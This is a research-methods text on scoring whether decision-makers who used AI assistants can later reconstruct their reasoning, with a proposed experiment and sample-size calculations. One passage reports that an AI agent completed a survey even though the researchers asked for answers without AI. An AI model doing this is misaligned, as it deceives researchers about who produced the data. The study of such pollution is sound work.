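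Her expertise makes this hard to detect. A trainee who invented a reason might misread the rules or overlook an obvious objection, which would give the tribunal something to question. The caseworker's account has no such flaws, and she believes it herself. If a tribunal member asks what would have changed her mind, she can answer because she knows what normally would.

Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners about supervising AI-assisted programming for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, and a staff engineering manager described the same gap between competence and explanation. He had found some components of a system impossible to modify because he had lost track of "why they are now where they are". Another practitioner described generated code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". The interviews did not test memory, and the manager may never have known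 the reasons he was looking for, but he noticed that they were missing. The caseworker may never notice that she has forgotten the reason for a particular refusal, because she has a good general reason ready for almost any refusal.

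## How to score a later account

A researcher who wants to know what the caseworker remembers has to score separately whether her account matches her reasoning on the day, whether the reasoning is good, and whether she remembers it. Someone who judged the account by how convincing it was would accept a good general reason, even if it wasn't her reason on the day.

If she tells the tribunal that she was behind with her work and followed the assistant, her reasoning was bad, but she may be remembering it perfectly. If she gives the standard argument for recent evidence, her reasoning is good, but it may not be what she thought at the time. If she works out her reasons again from the file, her account may be good and match the original without her remembering any of it.

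Measures of what people keep after using AI usually score the quality of their judgements. For example, Trattner's protocol for studying AI-assisted fact-checking defines a Tool-Removal Cost, the immediate effect of having or not having the tool, and an Epistemic Transfer Effect, the difference in performance after a delay. To score how well a later account matches a person's original reasoning, a researcher needs a decision-time record, which is evidence of that reasoning from when the person was making the decision.

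### Ways of recording the reasoning

| Record | What it captures | What it misses | How it may change the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Thoughts as they occur, including ones she later drops | Anything she does not put into words | Slows her down, and changes more if she has to explain herself |
| Short written reasons | The reasons she is ready to give when she decides | Discarded ideas, and reasons she would rather not write down | May send her looking for reasons, and help her remember them |
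| Interaction log | What she opened, in what order, and what she typed | What she made of it | Probably little, unless she expects her manager to read it |
| Eye tracking or reading times | Which passages she looked at, and for how long | Whether she understood or believed them | May remind her that someone is watching |

Ericsson and Simon held that people who simply voice their thoughts work more slowly but otherwise think much as they would in silence. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best reviewed 94 studies and largely agreed. Thinking aloud did not reliably change how well people did a task, but people tended to do better when told to explain their thinking. A researcher should therefore ask the caseworker to say what she is thinking, and avoid asking her why.

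Written reasons are easier to collect but more likely to change the decision, as they did for the students in Tao and colleagues' study. People who write their reasons down may also remember more later than colleagues who don't. A form completed at the end of a case may contain rationalisations, like the reasons people gave for choosing faces they had not in fact chosen.

A log avoids these problems because the caseworker does nothing extra, but it records only what she did, not why. Trattner treats time spent on the evidence as an indirect, noisy sign that someone checked it, and his proposed statistical model for inferring checks from such signs still needs validation. The log is most useful alongside another record. If the caseworker writes that she read the doctor's letter closely but the log shows she never opened it, the researcher knows not to trust that statement.

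### Scoring practitioners against a record

*Helping Users Recall Their Reasoning Process* (Lipford, Stukes and colleagues, 2010) compared what ten finance professionals remembered of a task with a record of how they had done it. The participants, who averaged almost ten years' experience, spent 20 minutes searching 300 invented bank transfers for suspicious ones, thinking aloud while software logged their actions. Immediately afterwards, with only a list of their findings in front of them, they described their strategies and the steps that had led them to each suspicious transfer.

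Participants described 23 strategies correctly and got only two wrong. But of the 27 accounts they gave of their steps, one was complete and correct, 21 were partly right, and five were wrong. One analyst remembered a mismatch and a spike in payments but had forgotten the odd combination of raw materials, food, and arts and crafts that led her to the transfer. When participants could not remember what they had done, they described what they had been trying to do, much as the caseworker falls back on her general rule about old letters.

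About a year later, the researchers repeated the exercise with ten practitioners, two of whom had taken part before. This time, after recalling what they could, participants looked at a display of their own log. Nobody asked them for reasons, but everyone gave some, five each on average, and they sounded more confident than before. None of the reasons appeared wrong, but the researchers could confirm only about half from the recordings. The others may have been real memories of thoughts that participants had not said aloud, or explanations that occurred to them when they saw the log.

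Lipford and colleagues' results show that a scorer needs separate categories for a reason that contradicts the record and a reason that is merely absent from it, since only a contradiction is good evidence of an error. Their participants worked without AI and answered straight away, so the results do not show what people remember after a delay or after losing an assistant.

### Eight reasons on the day, seven at the hearing

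Suppose the caseworker thought aloud on the morning she refused the claim, and the recording contains eight reasons. Six weeks later, with the case file but no recording, she gives seven reasons, five of which match the recording. Equally experienced caseworkers who never handled the claim read the same file and give the reasons they think she had.

| Reason in the record | In her later account? | Fresh readers who give it |
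|---|---|---|
| The physiotherapist saw the claimant last month | Yes | 90% |
| The note records that he walks to appointments | Yes | 90% |
| The doctor's letter is two years old | Yes | 80% |
| The letter does not mention any examination | No | 50% |
| The claim form does not mention a walking aid | Yes | 40% |
| The claimant did not send a newer letter | No | 30% |
| The assistant's page quoted the note correctly | No | 10% |
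| She thought of ringing the doctor and decided against it | Yes | 10% |

Coverage is the share of the recorded reasons that appear in her later account, and accuracy is the share of her later reasons that appear in the record. If $r$ is the number of reasons in the record, $a$ the number in her account and $m$ the number that match, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{m}{r} = \frac{5}{8} = 62.5\%$$

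$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{m}{a} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 71\%$$

A researcher needs both figures. The caseworker could raise her coverage by listing every reason anyone might have for refusing a claim, but her accuracy would fall. She could also get 100 per cent accuracy by giving only one obvious reason. Her two unmatched reasons may be inventions, or the record may be incomplete because she had those thoughts at the time but did not voice them, in which case her accuracy could be higher than 71 per cent.

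The percentages in the last column add up to 400, so fresh readers match four of the eight reasons on average, which is a coverage of 50 per cent. This is the fresh-reader baseline, which is a proposal and not an established measure. The caseworker's coverage is 12.5 percentage points higher. If she would have done at least as well as the readers without memory, then memory adds at most 12.5 points to her score.

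She may still remember all five reasons, but most readers can find three of them in the file, so mentioning those three is weak evidence that she remembers them. Her statement that she thought of ringing the doctor is much stronger evidence, because only one reader in ten guesses it. Researchers could give more weight to reasons that readers rarely guess, or choose claims on which competent people reason differently.

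A single case also can't support much of a conclusion, since one more or one fewer match would change her coverage by 12.5 points. And her lead could come from habit, if she considers ringing the doctor in nearly every such claim. To test this, a researcher could score the same account against the records of similar claims she refused that month. If it fits those almost as well, it describes how she usually decides.

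### Everyone needs the same papers

In *Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions*, Dou, Jeong and colleagues came close to measuring a fresh-reader baseline. Their ten analysts did the same task as Lipford and colleagues' first group, and may well have been the same people. Four students who knew the software but had no training in fraud detection then studied each analyst's log, without hearing the recordings, and wrote down what they thought the analyst had done. They correctly identified 60 per cent of the strategies, 60 per cent of the methods and 79 per cent of the findings, though for a finding they only had to notice that the analyst had made a decision, not what it was.

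Comparing this result with Lipford and colleagues' can't show how much the analysts remembered, because the two papers used different scoring rules and gave people different materials. The strangers who recovered well over half of the methods had the logs in front of them, while the analysts, who could give a complete account of their own steps only once in 27 attempts, had only a list of findings. Dou and colleagues did not use the comparison to judge the analysts' memory.

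The same thing would happen at the benefits office if the caseworker and the readers had different materials during the test. If she had her own notes and the readers had only the file, some of her lead could come from the notes. If she answered from memory while the readers had all sixty pages, they might beat her even if she remembered the morning well. Both sides also need the same question and the same time with the papers, and the readers need to be told that she refused the claim, since she already knows.

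Readers will still be unable to recover some reasons. Two of the analysts had relied on spikes in a chart, and the students could not work out their methods because the logs did not show what the chart looked like. If the caseworker took an idea from the assistant's lost page, her readers may not find it in the file. She will then rightly get credit for remembering it, but the score won't show whether the idea was hers or the assistant's. The students also identified more findings and methods as they worked through more logs, so a researcher should vary the order in which readers see the cases.

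### When do two reasons match?

On the day of the decision, the caseworker said the doctor's letter was two years old. At the hearing, she says the doctor's evidence was "out of date". Some coders would call this a match, and others would give it half a point because she has lost the detail. This choice can change the score considerably. Dou and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong, for example if a student named four of the five keywords an analyst had searched for. Giving such answers half a point would have raised the score for strategies from 60 to 71 per cent and the score for methods from 60 to 73 per cent.

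Researchers should therefore settle the rule before they see any accounts, and use it for fresh readers as well. They also have to decide what a match requires beyond mentioning the same fact. If the caseworker now says the letter's age helped the claimant, because his condition had clearly lasted for years, she is using the same fact for the opposite purpose, and her answer should not count as a match. Researchers could also ask on both occasions which reason was decisive, and score that answer separately, because evaluative reasoning includes how a person weighed each consideration.

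Two coders should judge the matches independently, without knowing whether an account comes from the decision-maker or a fresh reader. If they know, they may read the caseworker's vague phrases generously because they expect her to remember. In Dou and colleagues' study, one author did all the grading. Lipford and colleagues had one researcher code the accounts and another check the coding, which catches mistakes but does not show whether two people working independently would reach the same scores.

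Simple percentages exaggerate how well coders agree, because they would sometimes agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of judgements on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders judge 100 possible matches, agree on 86 of them, and each accept 40 as matches. By chance they would both accept 0.4 × 0.4 of the items and both reject 0.6 × 0.6, so $p_e$ is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.34/0.48, or about 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

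### Questions that a memorised rationale would not answer

By the hearing, the caseworker may have memorized an explanation. A tribunal could test whether she understands it by changing the evidence and asking her what follows. Trattner has designed such questions, which he calls flip questions. In each, he lists several changes in how someone obtained the evidence, keeps the findings the same, and asks which change would alter the right answer.

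One of them concerns his sports-drink claim, for which the evidence is insufficient because the only trial tested trained athletes. The options are that the trial tested people who rarely exercise, tested younger athletes, lasted ten weeks instead of eight, or used a cycling test instead of a running test. Only the first would change the verdict, and a person who has learned only that the evidence is insufficient can't work that out.

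A flip question for the caseworker might be what would have happened if a different physiotherapist at the clinic had seen the claimant, if the doctor's letter had arrived by e-mail, or if the physiotherapist had copied the remark about walking from a three-year-old record. If the remark had been copied, the note would lose its main advantage, which is that it reports a recent observation. A caseworker who has only memorised that the note was recent may miss this.

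But an expert who has forgotten the claim could still answer flip questions correctly by reading the file, so they test her understanding rather than her memory. Trattner designed them as a way to practice a rule and has so far explored their effects only in simulations. He also notes that someone who has seen a correct verdict can start from it and look only for the decisive feature.

To turn flip questions into a memory test, a researcher could ask the caseworker which changes would have altered her own decision, once on the day she made it and again six weeks later. The scorer would compare the two sets of answers and ignore whether they were right. Mistakes in her first answers would be especially useful, because a fresh reader who reasons correctly would be unlikely to reproduce them.

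Policy capturing tests a stated rationale against behaviour in many cases. The researcher asks people how much weight they give to each kind of information, and calculates from their decisions how much weight they appear to give it. Suppose the caseworker divides 100 points between the medical evidence (50), the claimant's own description (30) and the assistant's recommendation (20). She then rates the strength of sixty invented claims in which these three things vary independently, and the researcher fits an equation to her ratings:

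$$\text{rating} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3$$

Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ measure, on the same scale, how strongly the medical evidence, the description and the recommendation favour the claimant. If $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are in the ratio 20 to 20 to 60, her ratings mostly followed the assistant, even if she sincerely believes she relies on medical evidence.

The sixty claims have to include some in which the assistant is wrong, because in real files its recommendation will usually agree with the evidence, and the equation then can't show which of the two she was following. Even a well-designed set of claims shows only her usual practice, and she may have departed from it when she refused this claim. The equation can also predict her ratings without describing how she thinks.

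Lipford and colleagues cite research in which doctors recalled little of their own diagnostic policies. But people may recognise a policy that they can't state. In 1989, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty reported that many students who had rated possible roommates could identify the weights calculated from their own ratings in a set that included other people's. Recognising a policy still falls short of giving an account of it.

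### The Personal Understanding Statement

The most detailed set of tests for a decision-maker comes from AI safety. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that managers will approve AI systems because of polished documents, some written by AI, that nobody properly understands. They propose that the decision-maker should write a Personal Understanding Statement, which claims that they understand enough to make the decision and gives evidence for that claim.

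The statement covers four subjects: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each subject, the person must show they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. Barrett and colleagues wrote sample tests for a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent. The examples below concern the system and its surroundings.

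| Ability | Sample test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then take questions for 15 minutes | The colleague can restate the dangers and safeguards, and the answers do not fall back on "the case says so" |
| Reason | Rebuild the routes to harm with the safety documents closed | The routes match those in the documents, or the person can defend any additions |
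| Predict | Say how the risks would shift under six changes not disclosed beforehand, such as halving the capacity of the human overseers | At least five predictions are right or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are | The person finds and explains them all |
| Revise | Say what evidence would change the recommendation, in either direction | Each condition is concrete, measurable and relevant to an important claim |

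The person also lists what they do not understand and says whether the decision depends on it. They may rely on someone else's understanding if they say so and justify doing so. In her list, the caseworker could admit that she does not know how the assistant ranks evidence and say whether that matters to the refusal.

Barrett and colleagues devised the tests but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows how practical they are or whether they identify people who understand a decision. While drafting the statements, members of the team had to admit gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had worked on directly.

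Most of the pass criteria compare answers with the safety case or leave them to an expert's judgement. A manager who joined a year after the decision could therefore pass by studying the documents, while the manager who made it could fail despite remembering her reasoning exactly, if that reasoning was poor. To use the tests for reconstruction, a researcher would have to give them at the time of the decision and score later answers against the original ones. Taking the tests the first time might well change the decision and strengthen memory for it, as making any demanding record can.

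### What reached the person who signed

Many decisions pass through several people or systems before someone authorises them, and that person may never have seen the earlier reasoning. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how doubts and conditions can disappear along the way, and calls this loss "qualification attrition". For example, an analyst might write, with moderate confidence, that one option performs best if demand stays high and a certain supplier remains available. By the time this reaches an executive, it may have become "analysis identifies Option A as optimal", even if each person or system in between summarised competently.

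Hill proposes comparing successive versions of a recommendation and coding whether assumptions, uncertainties, sources, dependencies, dissent and conditions are kept, weakened or dropped. Researchers would then ask the people who authorised the decision for its main grounds and qualifications, and compare their answers with the documents that show how the recommendation developed. Hill's paper is conceptual and contains no data. He does not propose a delay before the questions, although a researcher could add one.

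The documents record other people's reasoning as well as the manager's, so a poor match may not mean the manager forgot anything. A researcher should score the account twice, once against the whole history and once against the briefing the manager received. Suppose the original analysis contains ten qualifications, the briefing includes four of them, and the manager names three of those four a month later. The account covers 30 per cent of the qualifications in the analysis but 75 per cent of those in the briefing. Six of the seven missing qualifications were never in the briefing, so a better memory could have recovered only one more.

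## An experiment that would answer the question

A researcher with a scoring method still has to decide who uses an assistant, when to question people and which papers to give them. Trattner addresses most of these choices in the evaluation protocol he released in August 2026 and revised in September. The protocol measures a general skill, how well people judge new claims once the assistant is gone, but a researcher could adapt much of it to measure case memory.

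### What Trattner's protocol measures

Participants practise judging whether claims are true. Researchers randomly assign each of them to one of four conditions:

- answer-first AI, where the assistant gives its verdict and explanation before the person records a judgement;
- evidence-first AI, where the person sees the evidence and has to make a first judgement before the assistant reveals the same verdict and explanation;
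- active practice, where the person judges similar claims without AI;
- no additional practice, where the person spends the same time on something unrelated.

After a delay of perhaps 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the average accuracy on this test after one kind of practice, $c$, minus the average accuracy after another, $k$:

$$\text{ETE}(c,k) = \bar{Y}^{\,\text{delayed}}_{c} - \bar{Y}^{\,\text{delayed}}_{k}$$

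The Tool-Removal Cost is about how much the assistant helps now. Soon after practice, people from the AI conditions judge some more new claims, and researchers randomise whether they have the assistant for each one. The cost is their accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it:

$$\text{TRC}(c) = \bar{Y}^{\,\text{with AI}}_{c} - \bar{Y}^{\,\text{without AI}}_{c}$$

A calculator would have a high Tool-Removal Cost even for someone whose arithmetic had never changed, so a high Tool-Removal Cost does not show that anyone has lost a skill.

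Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which people score 70 per cent on the delayed test after practising with AI, 70 per cent after active practice and 60 per cent after no additional practice. The Tool-Removal Cost is 20 points. The Epistemic Transfer Effect of AI practice is then 0 points compared with active practice and 10 points compared with no additional practice. If the estimates are precise enough, the first comparison fits what Trattner calls "verification on loan", because people score 20 points higher while they have the assistant but later do no better than they would have after unaided practice. The second comparison shows that they did learn something. A researcher who made only one comparison could correctly report either that the assistant taught people nothing special or that it taught them a good deal, depending on which comparison it was.

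Trattner also describes a real study that shows how easily the measurements can go wrong. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources. In the test of AI's immediate benefit, the answer-first group scored 88.6 per cent with AI and 69.2 per cent without it, and the evidence-first group scored 92.1 per cent with AI and 64.3 per cent without it. But everyone had AI for the first four claims and not for the last four, so tiredness or practice could have affected the gaps, and Trattner does not count them as Tool-Removal Costs.

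His delayed test has to use new claims, because people who saw the old ones again might remember the verdicts. But a tribunal asks about the caseworker's memory of a claim she has already decided, and neither of his measures would test that memory.

### A design for case memory

The following design is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tried it. It keeps Trattner's random assignment and new cases, and adds questions about old cases.

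1. Practitioners from one occupation, such as benefits caseworkers, each decide nine invented claims with realistic files. Researchers draw the nine at random from a much larger bank.
2. Researchers randomly assign each practitioner to no AI, answer-first AI or evidence-first AI for all nine claims.
3. Most practitioners think aloud as they decide, and software logs which documents they open.
4. An interviewer asks each practitioner for the reasons behind three of the decisions the same afternoon, another three after ten days, and the last three after six weeks.
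5. At each interview, the practitioner answers about one claim from memory alone, one with the file, and one with the file and the AI transcript.
6. At the last interview, everyone also judges several new claims without AI.

No practitioner answers questions about the same claim twice, because answering early can strengthen or distort what someone remembers later. Each practitioner uses one kind of assistance throughout, since someone who had just worked evidence-first might keep the habit after switching. The new claims can also measure how the assistance affects general skill only if each person has used just one kind.

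People in the group without AI have no transcript, so at each interview they answer questions about two claims with the file instead. The design therefore has 24 combinations of assistance, delay and papers, rather than the 27 that three kinds of each would give.

Nine claims are a reasonable amount of work. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. The doctors averaged ten to twelve minutes per case, so nine files of similar length would take a little over an hour and a half. They received $100 or $199 for an hour, depending on seniority, which gives an idea of the cost. Everett and colleagues scored the doctors' reasoning using their written notes on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. These notes could also have served as a decision-time record if someone had questioned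 the doctors again later.

Their trial also suggests that the assistant's page should be fixed in advance. The AI was told to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If this happened in the proposed experiment, the evidence-first and answer-first groups would get different advice, and the researcher could not tell whether the timing or the advice had mattered. However, practitioners cannot ask a fixed page anything, so the transcript will lack the questions that would have shown what they were thinking.

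The experiment could record participants' reasoning the way *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) did. Researchers recorded doctors as they made decisions about patients with sepsis, sometimes with AI, and told them to "think out loud and explain to me how you are reasoning". It would be better to ask participants only to think out loud, and not to explain their reasoning.

#### Wrong recommendations

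Each claim in the bank has two versions of the assistant's page, one sound and one with a serious error. Each practitioner in the AI groups gets nine pages, three of them wrong, assigned so that each interview and each set of papers has one wrong page.

If the assistant were always right, the experiment couldn't distinguish people who thought the case through from people who simply agreed with the assistant, since both would reach the right decision and could later give the same good reasons. Errors can show which details people took from the assistant. For example, if the page lists a two-year-old doctor's letter as five years old, and the caseworker says "five years" from memory six weeks later, she almost certainly got it from the assistant.

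Several studies have included deliberate errors, at different rates. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who believed they were reading mammograms with a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Three errors in nine is close to Dratsch's rate, but it is still more than a good assistant would make and may make practitioners wary.

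The errors should be in facts about an invented claimant, such as a date, rather than in the rules for deciding claims. The experimenters can then wait until the last interview to tell practitioners about the errors, without the risk that they apply a false rule in their real work in the meantime.

#### Fresh readers

Fresh readers from the same occupation get the same papers as the decision-makers. For claims that decision-makers recall without papers, the readers get only the information in the interviewer's question, such as the claimant's name and the outcome. The readers need only one interview because they have no memories of the decisions that could fade.

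Researchers have to compare the readers' answers with each assistance group's records separately. The figures below are invented. They show the share of recorded reasons that people give after six weeks when they have the file.

| | No AI | Answer-first AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | 60% | 65% |
| Fresh readers | 40% | 58% |
| Decision-makers' lead | 20 points | 7 points |

The assistant's users had adopted standard reasons that almost anyone could find in the file, and their memory may have added only seven points. The apparent improvement in memory in the first row may therefore be misleading. The claims that practitioners recall without papers are a useful check, since readers can guess much less there.

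#### A group with no record

Thinking aloud may change how people decide and help them remember the decision. A randomly chosen quarter of each assistance group therefore decides in silence, and nobody asks them for reasons until the interviews. Researchers can't score their accounts against a record of their reasoning, but they can see whether the silent practitioners accept more of the wrong recommendations, give fewer reasons later, or make more mistakes about things researchers can check in the log, such as whether they opened the doctor's letter. If they do, the results from the other practitioners probably overstate what people would remember in an ordinary office.

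Even participants in the silent group know they are in an experiment. Churina and colleagues similarly point out that, in their own design, any request to evaluate a claim prompts some reflection.

### Which comparison answers which question

In the table, "lead" means how much better decision-makers match their own records than fresh readers with the same papers do.

| To isolate | Compare | Keep the same |
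|---|---|---|
| Assistance | The leads of the answer-first and no-AI groups | Delay and papers |
| When the recommendation appears | The leads of the answer-first and evidence-first groups | Delay and papers |
| Delay | Leads the same day, after ten days and after six weeks | Assistance and papers |
| Test materials | Leads with memory alone, the file, and the file and transcript | Assistance and delay |
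| Whether assistance speeds up forgetting | How much the lead of each assistance group falls over six weeks | Papers |
| Whether papers matter more with time | The difference between two sets of papers, the same day and after six weeks | Assistance |
| Whether papers help AI users more | The difference between memory alone and the file, in each assistance group | Delay |
| The effect of recording | Practitioners who thought aloud and those who worked in silence | Assistance, delay and papers |
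| General skill | Accuracy on new claims in each assistance group | Delay, and no AI for anyone |

The comparison on new claims measures an Epistemic Transfer Effect, with the no-AI group as the active-practice group. Without a group that had no practice, the comparison can't show whether anyone learned from the nine claims. This hardly matters for people who decide claims every working day.

Practitioners in the evidence-first group also make an extra judgement and may spend longer on the file. If they remember more, the researcher can recommend that way of working but can't say which part of it helped.

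Comparing the groups over time shows whether the assistant's users had less to remember from the start or forgot faster. Suppose the no-AI group's lead falls from 30 points the same afternoon to 18 after six weeks. If the answer-first group's lead falls from 20 points to 8, both groups have lost 12 points, and the assistant's users had less to remember from the start. If it falls from 30 to 8, they started with the same lead as the no-AI group and forgot faster.

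The researcher has to decide in advance whether to measure the loss in points or as a proportion of the starting score. A fall from 30 to 18 and a fall from 20 to 8 are both losses of 12 points, but the first is a loss of 40 per cent and the second 60 per cent. Measured proportionally, then, the answer-first group forgot faster in both examples.

The transcript will help decision-makers give more of their recorded reasons, but it will also help fresh readers. If both groups improve by ten points, people have only learned from the transcript what the assistant argued, but if decision-makers improve by twenty while fresh readers improve by ten, it has probably reminded the decision-makers of something. This comparison also comes closest to measuring a Tool-Removal Cost for case memory, because it shows what someone loses when the office doesn't keep the transcript.

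### Threats to the result

After the first afternoon, practitioners know that someone may ask for their reasons, and some will start rehearsing them or keeping notes. Researchers can describe the later appointments simply as further casework tasks, collect all papers, and ask at the end who had expected the questions. They should also randomly assign some practitioners to skip the early interviews and answer for the first time after six weeks. If this group remembers much less than the others, the early interviews helped the others remember, even though they covered different claims. A little expectation is realistic, though, because caseworkers know that claimants can appeal.

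Removing the assistant would serve no purpose if participants used another AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, two websites where people answer surveys for money. They suspected 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk of using AI to write answers. They relied mainly on signs such as copying a question and pasting text from elsewhere, and could not confirm that any particular answer came from an AI.

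None of their remedies was fully convincing. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but the groups were so small that the drop from 8 per cent could have been chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 per cent of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. In February 2026, they tested three AI agents that can fill in web pages on their own. When they requested answers without AI, the agents from Anthropic and Google refused to complete the survey every time, but Perplexity's finished it in 7 of 30 attempts. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) likewise warns that participants may hand over entire studies to such agents.

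The simplest remedy for this experiment is to avoid online surveys. Practitioners could decide the claims on the researchers' computers and answer the interviewer aloud, in a room without a telephone, which is also closer to a hearing. Practitioners may still use AI in their own jobs during the six weeks, which could affect how they judge the new claims. Researchers can't prevent this, but they can ask about it.

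One of nine invented claims is easier to remember than one of 240 real ones, so the experiment will probably overestimate how well practitioners can reconstruct their reasoning. Researchers can make the task harder by writing the claims in groups of similar cases. For example, three claims might each include an old doctor's letter that conflicts with a recent therapist's note, with a different fact deciding each claim. If a practitioner's account of one claim fits her record of another better, she has mixed them up, which may well happen at real appeals too.

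Some practitioners will also depart from their instructions. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 70 doctors did, for instance by pasting in a case without their own answer, and all six were in the group that was supposed to answer first. Everett and colleagues included the six in the main analysis, but when they excluded them, a difference in speed between the groups became statistically significant. Researchers who exclude people for such reasons are no longer comparing the randomly assigned groups, so the main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group.

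### When no difference is found

If the experiment finds no significant difference between caseworkers who used AI and those who did not, the office cannot conclude from this that the assistant does no harm to memory. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent. The experiment may just have been too small to find it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* notes that scientists still routinely mistake non-significant results for evidence of no effect, despite repeated warnings.

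To support a claim of no meaningful difference, a researcher sets a margin beforehand, which is the smallest difference that would matter. The researcher then uses an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. With a margin of 5 points and the usual 5 per cent significance level, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −5 and +5.

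A study can easily fail to show either a difference or equivalence. Trattner describes a study of 552 adults, 474 of whom judged sixteen new claims after a median of eight days. The evidence-first group had somewhat lower odds of answering correctly than the answer-first group (odds ratio 0.79, confidence interval 0.62 to 1.002), but the difference fell just short of significance. An equivalence test with a margin of 5 points was also inconclusive.

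### How many people, and how many cases?

Equivalence takes a lot of people to establish. In his theory of checking and forgetting, Trattner calculates that an experiment with a margin of 2 points needs about 530 people in each condition. A margin of 3 points would need about 240, and a margin of 1 point about 2,100. The usual formula gives nearly the same result:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

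$\Delta$ is the margin and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The other two numbers come from accepting a 5 per cent risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80 per cent chance of correctly showing it. With $s$ at 11.2 points and $\Delta$ at 2, the formula gives 537.

To get this figure, Trattner assumed that the true difference was exactly zero and took the standard deviation from simulated people, who each judged 18 new claims. If there is a real difference, even one too small to matter, the experiment needs more people. The simulated people also seem to have differed little in ability. Through luck alone, the score of someone with a 65 per cent chance of judging each claim correctly would vary by about 11 points from one set of 18 to the next, which leaves little of the standard deviation to be explained by ability. Real practitioners probably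 differ more in ability than the simulated people did.

Most importantly, the figure is for general skill. Nobody knows how much scores for case memory vary, so a researcher would need a pilot study before choosing a number. A margin of 2 points may also be too strict. If a record contains eight reasons, losing 2 points means losing about one reason across every six claims, and losing 5 points means losing two reasons across every five claims.

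Because each practitioner decides several claims, the experiment needs fewer practitioners. Suppose that practitioners' true averages differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that one person's score varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 25. The variance of a practitioner's average over $m$ claims is then

$$s^2 = 10^2 + \frac{25^2}{m}$$

Putting this into the formula above gives the approximate number of practitioners needed in each group.

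| Claims per practitioner | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 210 | 1,320 |
| 9 | 120 | 730 |
| Unlimited | 70 | 430 |

Using nine claims per practitioner instead of one would reduce the number of practitioners needed by about three-quarters. Adding more claims beyond nine would reduce it less, because they provide more information about the same people but none about others. The nine claims also have to cover three delays, so a comparison that uses only the six-week interviews has three claims per person and needs the larger numbers in the second row.

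Extra answers about the same few claims can't show what would happen with other claims either. The assistant may weaken memory for a claim with a long file but have no effect on memory for a simple one. If its effect varies between claims with a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with a margin of 5 points needs at least 35 different claims, and one with a margin of 2 points at least 215, however many practitioners take part. *Power contours* (2019) explains the general rule that the number of different items and the variation between them limit what an experiment can detect, even with infinitely many participants.

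*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that if researchers want to generalise beyond their cases, their analysis has to treat the cases as a sample, just as it does the people. Otherwise the false positive rate rises as they add participants, and can approach 100 per cent. Everett and colleagues planned their trial around a target of 225 answers and treated the six patients as fixed. That was reasonable for comparing two ways of working on those six patients, but it gives weaker grounds for conclusions about other patients.

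This is why each practitioner's nine claims should come from a large bank. With a bank of 72 claims and the same assumptions as before, an experiment with a margin of 5 points would need about 220 practitioners per group instead of 120.

Researchers also have to recruit extra people, because some won't return. Trattner suggests dividing the number needed by the share expected to return. In the study he describes, 86 per cent came back after about eight days. If 60 per cent of caseworkers came back after six weeks, a researcher who needed 220 in each group would have to recruit 367 per group, or about 1,100 in all, before adding fresh readers and the practitioners who decide in silence. Even then, the people who return may be those who remember most. The researcher should report how many people dropped out of each group and calculate how poorly they would have had to perform to change the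 result. Holding the interviews in paid working hours would probably bring more people back, which is another advantage of recruiting through employers.

Detecting a large effect would take far fewer practitioners than ruling out a small one. Under the same assumptions, about 30 per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points averaged over all nine claims. For the six-week claims alone, the same chance would require about 55 per group. A sensible first experiment would look for an effect of that size, and researchers would name one main comparison in advance. They should not expect it to settle the other questions in the table.

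### A version one office could run

A hospital or benefits agency could run a useful experiment with twenty staff. Each person would decide eight invented cases in a morning, four with the assistant they normally use and four without it. Half the staff would use the assistant on the cases that the other half decided alone. Everyone would write down their main reasons for each decision and hand in the notes. An interviewer would ask each person that afternoon for their reasons in four cases, two decided with the assistant and two without, and ask about the other four six weeks later. They would have the case file in front of them. Colleagues who had not seen the cases would also try to work out the reasons from the files.

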